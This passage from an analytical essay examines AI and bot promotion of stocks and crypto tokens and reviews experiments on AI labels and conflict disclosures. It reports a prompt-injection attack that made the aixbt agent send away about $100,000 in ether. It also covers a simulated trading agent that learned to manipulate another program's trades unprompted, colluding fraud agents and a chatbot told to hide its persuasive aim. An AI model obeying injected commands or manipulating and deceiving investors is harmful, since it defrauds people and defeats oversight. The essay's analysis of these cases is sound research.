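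Retweets made up 60% of the tweets in these bursts, compared with 23% in the whole collection. Many of the tweets listed a few famous companies alongside a string of obscure ones traded over the counter, and most of the companies had no business connection. Someone looking for news about Apple would also see the tickers of tiny companies. Among the over-the-counter stocks in these bursts, smaller companies tended to get more mentions than larger ones, the reverse of the normal pattern.

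The team then examined the 25,957 accounts that had posted or retweeted in the 100 largest bursts. Their software encoded each account's activity as a string of characters and flagged accounts with suspiciously similar strings. It classified 71% of the accounts as bots. Twitter suspended 37% of the accounts within about a year of the tweets, and the software had flagged 94% of the suspended accounts.

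Cresci and colleagues didn't measure whether the promoted stocks rose, and recommended that future research do so. Someone's decision to run the campaign is poor evidence that it worked, because bots are so cheap. If a bot's followers are mostly other bots, its retweets reach hardly anyone who could buy a share.

The clearest evidence that a tweet can move prices comes from 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that President Obama had been injured in an attack. US stocks quickly lost $136 billion in value. The fall is easy to attribute to the tweet because it was so sudden and the news was false. The effect of stock promotion is rarely so easy to isolate, and few promoters are as credible as the Associated Press.

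### Bots and crypto returns

Crypto tokens are easier to study because new ones appear constantly and trade around the clock. Bots also do much of the promotion. *Charting the Landscape of Online Cryptocurrency Manipulation* (2020) examined 7,441 Twitter accounts that spread invitations to online groups and found that 56.3% were bots or had been suspended. Earlier estimates put bots at 9% to 15% of accounts across Twitter. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes a network of automated accounts whose top hashtags were mostly about crypto.

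The best-known attempt to connect such bots with prices concerns FTX, the crypto exchange that collapsed in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also founded the trading firm Alameda Research. In August 2023 the Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies threats on social media, reported on tokens that Alameda had held before FTX listed them. At times, bots produced about half the Twitter chatter about five of them, according to CoinDesk's *Alameda-Linked Coins Pumped by Twitter Bots After FTX Listing, Report Shows* (2023). CryptoSlate's *Social media bots suspected in possible FTX crypto price manipulation, reveals report* gives a broader figure of around 20% for inauthentic accounts and says that bot chatter foreshadowed price changes.

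That isn't enough to show that the bots caused the changes. A listing on a large exchange can raise a token's price by giving many people a new way to buy it, and it also gives bots something to post about. A better test would compare these tokens with similar ones that FTX listed without a surge of bots. The timing also doesn't show who ran the bots, since Alameda and everyone else who owned the tokens had an obvious motive.

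In *Social Media Engagement and Cryptocurrency Performance*, Qureshi and Zaman (2022) studied 48 coins launched between 2019 and 2021. They collected 1.36 million tweets from the coins' first months and compared them with each coin's later returns. Coins with more bot posts generally had lower returns.

They also calculated how strongly people engaged with each coin. In its simplest form, their measure is:

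engagement = number of interactions ÷ (number of tweets × number of followers)

If an account with 10,000 followers posts five tweets about a coin and gets 20 likes in total, engagement is 20 ÷ 50,000, or 0.0004. Most of the coins scored between 0.00001 and 0.001. Returns were low at both ends of the scale. Qureshi and Zaman think that very low engagement means nobody is interested, while very high engagement probably comes from bots. Engagement predicted returns better than the number of bot posts did.

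None of this shows that bots push prices down. A promoter has more reason to use bots for a weak coin than for one that attracts buyers by itself. Most of the 48 coins also date from 2021, shortly before crypto prices crashed. If bots were more common around the later launches, the crash could explain part of the pattern.

*Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026), a newer study, found the opposite association in 6,000 memecoins from pump.fun, a site where anyone can launch a token. Coins with comment bots tended to rise further from launch to peak and then fall for longer. Coins with "bump" bots, another kind used to attract attention, also did better. Bots that tried to get a good trading position made little difference.

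The two results are compatible because they cover different parts of a coin's life. Suppose the share in the invented example rises from $1 to $1.30, a gain of 30%, and then falls back to $1, a loss of 23%. Bots would be associated with high returns in a study of peak prices and with low returns in a study of what happened afterwards. An ordinary pump and dump would produce both patterns.

The memecoin result is only an association. Comment bots have more time to find a coin that people keep trading, so they may be a result of its popularity rather than a cause.

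### Truth Terminal and aixbt

Unlike most of the bots in those studies, which hid what they were, Truth Terminal was openly artificial. Andy Ayrey created it as a personality that posts on X, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October 2024 somebody else launched a memecoin called GOAT, inspired by a crude joke the bot kept repeating. The bot was given a crypto wallet containing GOAT, and its promotion of the coin raised the value of its holding to more than $1 million, as Marino and Juels (2025) recount in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*.

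In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) calculated gains and losses up to February 2026 for 287,946 wallets that had bought GOAT. About 36% had made money, 54% had lost money and the rest had broken even. The median wallet was down one cent. The wallets had a combined net gain of $24.1 million, but the top 1% of the winners took 78% of the winners' profits.

Aixbt is an openly automated market commentator, also on X, with several hundred thousand followers. It posts opinions about other tokens and has a token of its own, which 421,080 wallets held on 30 November 2025. The agent then managed only $3,393, less than a cent per holder, so anyone buying the token was paying for aixbt's fame.

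Judging aixbt's recommendations would require comparing the tokens it praised with similar tokens it did not mention. The average return on its picks would be weak evidence by itself, because tokens of this kind tended to rise together in late 2024 and collapse together in 2025.

Marino and Juels report that an attacker fed aixbt commands that made it send away about $100,000 worth of the cryptocurrency ether. Readers knew throughout that aixbt was a machine, but they couldn't have learned from the label that a stranger was giving it instructions. An attacker could use the same kind of access to publish a recommendation.

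### How buyers of AI agent tokens fared

Truth Terminal and aixbt were part of a boom in tokens connected with AI agents. Yu and colleagues identified 1,035 crypto projects marketed as AI-based trading or investment agents, and analysed the results of 11 projects in detail. Two of the three authors work for Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, so their unflattering findings run against their employer's interests.

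The table gives results for the four projects that account for most of the wallets or most of the losses. Where the source gives no combined result, the table uses the average result multiplied by the number of wallets.

| Project | Wallets | Median result | Wallets in profit | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z / Eliza | 323,320 | −$3.93 | 26.1% | −$4.5 million |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | −$0.01 | 35.8% | +$24.1 million |
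| Zerebro | 222,433 | −$0.19 | 23.7% | +$8.4 million |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$29.69 | 6.2% | −$166 million |
| Seven smaller projects | 81,642 | −$21.05 to $0 | 4.3% to 27.5% | −$54 million |

The holders had together lost $191.7 million by February 2026, after being more than $2 billion ahead at the peak. About 87% of that loss comes from Aiccelerate DAO, which had 1% of the wallets, and a single wallet accounts for $56.7 million of it. Yu and colleagues inferred trades from daily changes in each wallet's balance, so they couldn't tell a purchase from a transfer. Some of the largest gains and losses may therefore come from people moving tokens between their own wallets.

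The results for typical holders are more reliable. About 62% of all wallets lost money, and the median holder did not gain in any project. The top 1% of profitable wallets took 81.4% of all gains, or $1.81 billion. That implies total gains of about $2.2 billion and losses of about $2.4 billion, so other holders' losses roughly matched the winners' gains.

The agent tokens fell by an average of 93% from their highest prices. SOL, the main token of the blockchain they ran on, fell by 54% from peak to trough during the study.

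Some of these projects had reason to exaggerate their automation, whereas disclosure rules assume that operators want to hide it. Of ten projects that Yu and colleagues examined more closely, only three actively traded pooled money. Developers told the researchers that many supposed agents were basic connections to other software. Even where the wallets were public, the researchers couldn't verify whether software or a person had approved a trade.

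### Token promotion on Moltbook

On Moltbook, a Reddit-like site that opened in January 2026, every author is supposed to be an AI agent, so readers already have the information that an automation disclosure would give them. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied the site's first nine days, when 27,269 agents published 137,485 posts.

Token promotion started almost immediately. In the largest coordinated operation, agents posting under 136 names published the same message 2,411 times to create units of a token called CLAW. These messages received an average score of only 1.3 in the site's voting. Posts containing crypto keywords had an average score of 34.3, compared with 96.3 for other posts, but the crypto posts drew more comments on average (4.5, compared with 3.4).

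The difference in average scores does not establish that agents distrust crypto promotion. The keywords used to identify crypto posts included "MOLT", which is also part of the site's name, so over half of all posts counted as crypto. A few extreme scores also distort the averages. The four highest-scoring posts had about 2.8 million points in total, and if all four belong to the non-crypto group, removing them would cut its average from 96.3 to about 51. One popular post included code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system.

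*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) covered a longer period and classified 3,378 of 228,684 posts as malicious. The largest group of these, about 200 posts from two accounts, advertised an automated trading-signal scam. People could also post through agent accounts, so not every post was written by an AI. Before Moltbook introduced a verification test, about 5,000 posts appeared in one minute, apparently from a single operator.

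Neither study measured what happened to token prices. Moltbook's voters were also mostly software agents, so a low score from them doesn't show that a human investor would have been cautious.

### Why openly automated promotion is weak evidence about labels

Buyers of GOAT could easily find out that an AI was promoting it, and more of them lost money than made money. An AI label alone doesn't stop people from buying a speculative asset.

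But these cases can't show whether a label makes people more careful, because nobody launched an identical coin with identical posts under a human name. Perhaps more people would have bought that coin and lost more money.

The buyers weren't typical investors, either. Many were attracted to GOAT mainly because its promoter, Truth Terminal, was an AI, whereas an AI label would ruin the appeal of the nurse from Ohio. Measuring a label's effect on ordinary readers requires a controlled test in which some people see a post with the label and others see the same post without it.

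### Byrd's trading simulation

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, could make a direct comparison because he used a simulated market. It replayed real orders from five days for eight stocks and one fund, with two programs trading alongside them.

The first program learned by trial and error, and its only reward was an increase in the value of its portfolio. It acted about every 30 seconds and could hold or bet against up to 1,000 shares. Each time, it also chose a number between −1 and 1. Byrd's software turned this number into a mood, such as "extremely negative", and a small language model wrote a social media post about the stock in that mood. The trading program had no information about what the number meant and no instructions to manipulate anyone.

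About once a minute, the second program sampled recent posts and used another model to classify each as positive, neutral or negative. It then traded on the assumption that the price would move with the prevailing sentiment.

Byrd ran 180 trials in which the first program traded without posting and another 180 in which it could also post. The table averages his results across the nine securities.

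| Average result per day | Without posts | With posts |
|---|---|---|
| First program | +$533 | +$803 |
| Sentiment follower | −$17.30 | −$19.75 |

The first program's profit rose by 50% on average, and the follower lost a further 14%. Byrd concludes that the first program learned to influence the follower's trades. If so, a trading agent could start manipulating a market without its operator asking for it or noticing.

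The follower's 14% average decline is only $2.45 a day, and its results for Amazon account for all of it. The follower did better in five of the nine securities. The first program gained $270 a day, more than a hundred times what the follower lost, so nearly all of the extra profit must have come from elsewhere in the simulated market. The first program's results also varied by well over $1,000 between trials for most of the securities, so some of the improvement may be luck.

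Byrd tested the first program on the same hour of trading it had learned from, which makes success easier. The replayed orders also couldn't react to its posts, whereas real traders might have learned to ignore them. The simulation usefully demonstrates how an agent could come to manipulate others, but the 50% figure is weak evidence of what it could earn in a real market.

The deceived reader was a program, so an AI label would have helped only if the program had checked for it. In principle, a programmer can easily make a trading system ignore every labelled post, which is more than anyone can expect of a busy human reader. But language models had also written all the other posts in the simulated feed, so a filter for AI-written text would have removed everything. A position disclosure would have been more useful because it could have distinguished an active trader's posts from the rest.

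### When fraudulent agents cooperate

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network in which ten malicious agents tried to defraud 100 ordinary users, also played by language models. The scams covered many kinds of online fraud, including false investment offers. The most successful malicious agents defrauded 17% of the users when they couldn't coordinate privately and 41% when they could.

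Ren and colleagues also tested putting fraud warnings, which are stronger than AI labels, on the malicious agents' posts and private messages. With one model playing the malicious agents, the warnings reduced the share of users defrauded from 15% to 10%, but the agents succeeded in 50% of their private conversations, up from 46%. Removing suspicious accounts reduced the share of users defrauded to 3%, and encouraging all the users to warn each other reduced it to 2%.

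The simulation had no asset price, and models played the victims. In another test, using a more capable model to play the ordinary users cut the share defrauded from 11% to 1%. The percentages therefore depend heavily on which model plays the victim and can't be used to estimate how many human investors such a group would deceive.

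## What experiments show about AI labels

Researchers test an AI label by showing some people a message with the label and others the same message without it. Most of these experiments have used messages about public policy. No published experiment seems to have tested investors' responses to the same stock promotion with and without an AI label, although a few have tested AI labels and conflict-of-interest disclosures on financial advice.

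### Labels on political messages

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. A language model had written all four messages. Some participants were told that "an expert AI model" had written theirs, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

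Support rose by 9.7 points on average, and by about the same amount in all three groups, although nearly everyone believed the labels (94.6% of those shown the AI label and 89.3% of those shown the human one). The AI label might still have reduced persuasion by up to two points, a fifth of the total effect, which the experiment could not reliably detect. A larger reduction is unlikely. However, the word "expert" may have made the AI label more persuasive, and real labels don't usually include such praise.

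Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a better sample of 3,861 British adults from randomly selected addresses. All read a news article about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. For about half, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy.

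The loss of perceived accuracy was much smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The survey took place in mid-2024, when about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about the technology. The loss may have shrunk since then.

People can also overlook or forget a label. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Some readers saw the AI image with a label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little on average, and participants were poor at remembering where the picture came from.

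Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labels had little effect in their experiment because the messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which readers can weigh regardless of who wrote the message. They expect labels to reduce persuasion more when AI writes personal, human-sounding appeals. The invented nurse from Ohio, who says she put her savings into a stock, makes that kind of appeal, so a label could make her story much less persuasive even if it has no effect on a list of arguments.

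### Disclosing what the software is trying to do

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 UK adults each had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group received no disclosure. Another saw the EU's AI label on a card before the conversation and on a banner throughout it. The last group saw the same label, but their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal that it was trying to persuade them.

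| Disclosure | Average shift toward the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label had no effect, but disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions cut its influence roughly in half. People who saw the instructions also supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

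The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of every group, including the unlabelled one, said so afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore caution that their result doesn't settle whether labels help in social media feeds, where readers may not know who wrote a post. The earlier experiment partly addresses this question. Only 31% of the people who saw an unlabelled message in that experiment thought an AI had written it, so the label gave most readers new information, but it still didn't make the message less persuasive.

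In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 participants discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner saying "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong made participants trust the chatbot less, but they remained about as convinced that they were in the right and were no more willing to make amends.

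This warning may have failed because it was vague. It described what the chatbot might do, whereas the quoted instructions described what it was going to do. Or people may find flattery harder to resist than argument, regardless of the warning's wording. No experiment has separated these explanations, but if the first is correct, standard disclaimers such as "may trade at any time" may also fail.

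### Experiments with financial advice

Investors seem to discount a forecast that involves AI. In *Man vs. Machine* (Stradi and Verdickt, 2024), 1,800 Americans with investment experience read a forecast that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would return 5% over the next year. The forecast came from analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs, from Goldman analysts using AI tools, or from an AI model alone. On average, participants closed about half the gap between their own forecast and the 5% figure. They adjusted their forecasts less when the analysts had used AI, and they found the AI model's forecast the least credible.

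The version attributed to an AI model also lacked the name of a famous bank, which may explain some of its low credibility. But the other two versions both named Goldman, so the weaker response to analysts who used AI is better evidence of distrust in the technology. An AI label might hurt an anonymous stock account's credibility less, because the account doesn't start with the credibility of a bank.

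Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, tried to separate the effect of the label from that of the writing style. They gave 285 US adults personal finance advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online forum, keeping the facts and the recommendation the same. The label was correct, missing or wrong. People preferred the planner's style even without a label, and correct labels made little difference.

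People rated the overall quality of the AI-style advice 0.42 standard deviations higher when it carried a false, non-AI label than when it had no label, which suggests that hiding the software's role can improve ratings. The false label also raised ratings of how well the advice fitted the situation by 0.42 standard deviations. But a correct AI label raised those ratings by 0.40, so the increase may have had nothing to do with the label being false.

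*Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), a fuller analysis of what appears to be the same experiment, reports that an expert label made the source seem more knowledgeable. In a Dutch survey experiment described in Netspar's *The effects of online financial endorsements on the investor behaviour* (2022), young investors considered an investment more reliable and less risky when the finfluencer claimed to be qualified. An operator can have a language model write like a financial planner and invent qualifications. An AI label would contradict those qualifications but not change the writing style.

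AI advice can change how people invest. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Koreans with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Each participant then received an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated recommendation and could revise their allocation. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over to the final portfolios. Adding a short explanation had no detectable effect.

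The experiment most like a promoter steering investors is Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Participants played for real money. They decided how much to invest in each of six rounds and then picked one of two funds that tracked the same fictional index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, while fund B charged 6 units and 3%. For somebody investing 45 units a round, the amounts left after fees, ignoring any growth, were:

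Fund A: (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.13

Fund B: (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.83

Fund A was better for participants investing less than 67 units, whatever the index did, and fund B was better for those investing 67 or more. Participants could ask an AI adviser for help, but it was secretly instructed to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. Some participants learned that the AI belonged to their bank and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice. Others consulted a human adviser and knew that the adviser could earn a bonus in the same way.

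| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no interest disclosed | 87% | 34% |
| AI, bank's interest disclosed | 90% | 35% |
| Human, interest disclosed | 80% | 49% |

Without advice, 64% of people chose the better fund. The AI's advice greatly shifted choices both toward and away from that fund, and disclosing the bank's interest did not weaken this effect.

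The disclosure was vague, however. Participants didn't learn how large the bonus was or, more importantly, which fund triggered it. Canadian regulators would reject such a disclosure from a finfluencer. The stakes were also tiny. Someone investing 100 units a round lost only about six pence on average by choosing the wrong fund, so participants had little reason to think hard about the bank's motives.

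Even explicit disclosure may not be enough to counter an AI's influence. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and others in which persuasive chatbots steered people toward sponsored products, and explicitly disclosing the sponsorship didn't significantly reduce the effect.

### Why stock promotion may differ from politics

An AI label might matter more when money is at stake. People who are about to invest their savings have a reason to ask who is advising them. A stock tip also tends to depend on claims that readers can't check, such as a contract the company is about to sign, so they have to judge the tip by its source.

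But people can buy a stock without believing what they read about it, whereas a political message works only if readers come to agree with it. A trader may think a stock post is nonsense and buy anyway, hoping to sell to somebody more gullible. Many buyers of GOAT, the token promoted by Truth Terminal, which was openly an AI, probably reasoned this way. Such a trader could treat the same AI label on 200 enthusiastic accounts as a useful sign that a pump has started.

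Average opinions may also be the wrong thing to measure. In a thin market, an order for 5,000 shares can raise the price by 10%. Suppose 10,000 people read a post, 50 of them would each have bought 1,000 shares, and a label deters 45 of those 50. The other five still buy 5,000 shares in total. The label would have protected most of the potential victims, but the price might still jump.

An ordinary survey experiment would be unlikely to detect even this large effect. If one reader in 200 is a likely buyer, a sample of 1,600 people contains about eight, too few for the label's effect on them to show in the overall results. Researchers would need to recruit people who already trade small stocks and record what they buy.

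Participants in these experiments also read only one message or talked to only one adviser. The operator of the 200 accounts relies on making them look like a crowd, and nobody seems to have tested whether labels weaken that impression.

### What labels do to the posts without them

Suppose software writes 300 of 1,000 posts about a stock, 200 for honest operators and 100 for a manipulator. Without labels, a reader who knows these proportions should think there is a 30% chance that any given post is automated. If the honest operators label their posts, 100 of the 800 unlabelled posts are automated, so the chance for an unlabelled post drops to 12.5%.

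When honest operators label their automated posts, a larger share of the unlabelled posts come from people, so readers are right to trust unlabelled posts more on average. But readers also extend that trust to a manipulator's unlabelled automated posts, which become more convincing as honest operators comply better.

Readers may also wrongly take a missing label as a sign that a post is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested labels on images that accompanied true and false claims. According to LeeYouk's summary in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), the labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images.

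These were pictures, and the effect may be different for short text posts. Still, earlier fact-checking research found a similar problem. Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand (2020) showed that putting warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate, which they called the implied truth effect.

Partial labelling is also normal. LeeYouk cites an audit in which Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin. Labels on text posts depend even more on the author's honesty.

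### Honest authors lose trust

Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in *The transparency dilemma* that people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust seems to fall because people consider AI use less legitimate. The effect persisted when the researchers reworded the disclosure, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

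The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* reports that people whose AI use was exposed by somebody else were trusted even less than those who disclosed it themselves. That gives a well-known analyst a reason to be honest, but very little reason to the operator of a three-week-old account, who can abandon it and open another.

This finding is consistent with the persuasion experiments, because people can think less of an author and still accept the argument. But the combination is unfortunate for disclosure policy, because a label may hurt an honest author's reputation without making readers any harder to persuade.

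A plain AI label can also make the software's role look larger than it was. LeeYouk interviewed someone who made finance and economics posts for an Instagram magazine and used AI to extend pictures to fit the layout. This person didn't disclose it because they worried that viewers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. The worry was reasonable, since Altay and Gilardi, whom LeeYouk also cites, attribute distrust of AI-labelled headlines to the assumption that AI did all the work.

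A real nurse who asks a chatbot to correct her spelling would face the same problem. "AI corrected the grammar" describes her post much better than "AI-generated". Manipulators could use the milder wording too, but they could also leave out the label.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Payment and position disclosures may have a different side effect. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar up close suggested a value. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. The researchers told some of the estimators that their adviser earned more if the estimate was high.

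Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden incentive to push the estimate up suggested about $20, and those whose incentive was disclosed suggested about $24. Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their average estimates were about $14, $17 and $18, in the same order. The estimators earned the least when the conflict was disclosed, although the disclosure was meant to protect them.

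One proposed explanation is that advisers who expect people to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. Another is that they may feel a warning gives them permission to be biased, since the other person now knows what to expect.

Later experiments found that the effect of disclosure depends on the situation. Church and Kuang (2009) reported that disclosure worked better when investors could punish a biased adviser. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and many avoided it if they would have to disclose it. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias where it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first.

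Disclosure can also pressure people to follow advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that when an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, people trusted the advice less but felt more obliged to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when people could decide in private. Someone reading a stock post at home can ignore it without offending anyone, so this pressure probably matters less online.

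The risk of exaggeration probably matters more. An anonymous operator resembles the advisers in the original experiment because he has no professional duty to clients and no reputation, and readers can't easily punish him. He can also tell a language model to make every post more enthusiastic and compare the results within an hour. A payment disclosure therefore needs to come with enforcement of securities law's existing ban on false and exaggerated claims.

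### Choosing what authors should disclose

For someone deciding whether to buy, the most promising disclosure is the author's position and any plan to trade. It comes closest to the disclosure that halved the chatbot's influence, because it reveals what the author is trying to achieve. A reader who sees "I own 500,000 shares and plan to sell half at $1.30" can also plan for 250,000 shares coming onto the market at that price.

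Disclosing the plan to sell is essential, because a holding by itself may attract buyers. Many investors like an author who owns the stock, since the author will also lose money if it falls. Paul Pierce allegedly showed his followers inflated holdings, which suggests that promoters understand this appeal. Experiments should compare "I own this stock" with "I own this stock and am about to sell it". If the first makes people more eager to buy, a rule that requires authors to disclose only their holdings would help manipulators.

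Payment disclosure has weaker support. It failed to protect people from the bank's chatbot, did little for shoppers in the experiment by Salvi and others, and backfired in the coin-jar experiment. But none of these experiments tested a statement as specific as "the company paid $20,000 for this campaign". Readers would also be much more surprised to see that sentence under 200 supposedly independent posts than to learn that a bank's adviser serves the bank.

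Disclosing automation is most useful when a post depends on a person being real, as the nurse's story does. A rule against inventing people, like the one X already has, targets this deception directly and doesn't require a real nurse to disclose that AI corrected her spelling.

### Informing readers and giving regulators a case

A disclosure rule can be worth having even if readers ignore every disclosure, because it makes the omission itself unlawful, as Section 17(b) does for hidden payments, and a regulator doesn't have to prove fraud. To prove a violation, the regulator needs the post and either evidence of the undisclosed payment or brokerage records showing the undisclosed position.

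Undisclosed automation is harder to prove because a finished post doesn't show whether a person typed or reviewed it. The regulator may need records from the platform or the AI company.

A rule gives the regulator this kind of case only if manipulators prefer to break it. Suppose stock posts worked like the policy messages, so that an AI label left them just as persuasive. The operator in version A could label all 200 accounts, still make about $75,000, and leave the regulator with no labelling violation. Suppose instead that disclosing the plan to sell halved the rise in the share price, from 30 cents to 15. The operator's profit on 250,000 shares would fall to $37,500. He could make $37,500 more by not disclosing the plan, but that would be a violation that is fairly easy to prove.

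The halving comes from an experiment with a chatbot that talked about politics, and nobody knows whether a share price would respond in the same way. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figure. If a manipulator can make a disclosure without losing anything, it neither protects readers nor catches manipulators. An AI label on the nurse's account passes this test, since the operator would have to give up the nurse persona. The operator of an account that only lists arguments for buying the stock might lose almost nothing by adding the label.

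Simple violations are also easy to commit by accident. A hobbyist may forget to mention 50 shares, or may not realize that a grammar tool uses AI. A severe penalty for omission alone would threaten these people most, because they use their own names and are easy to find. A small fine or a warning would be enough for them. Regulators could reserve heavy penalties for authors who omitted the disclosure and then sold to their readers.
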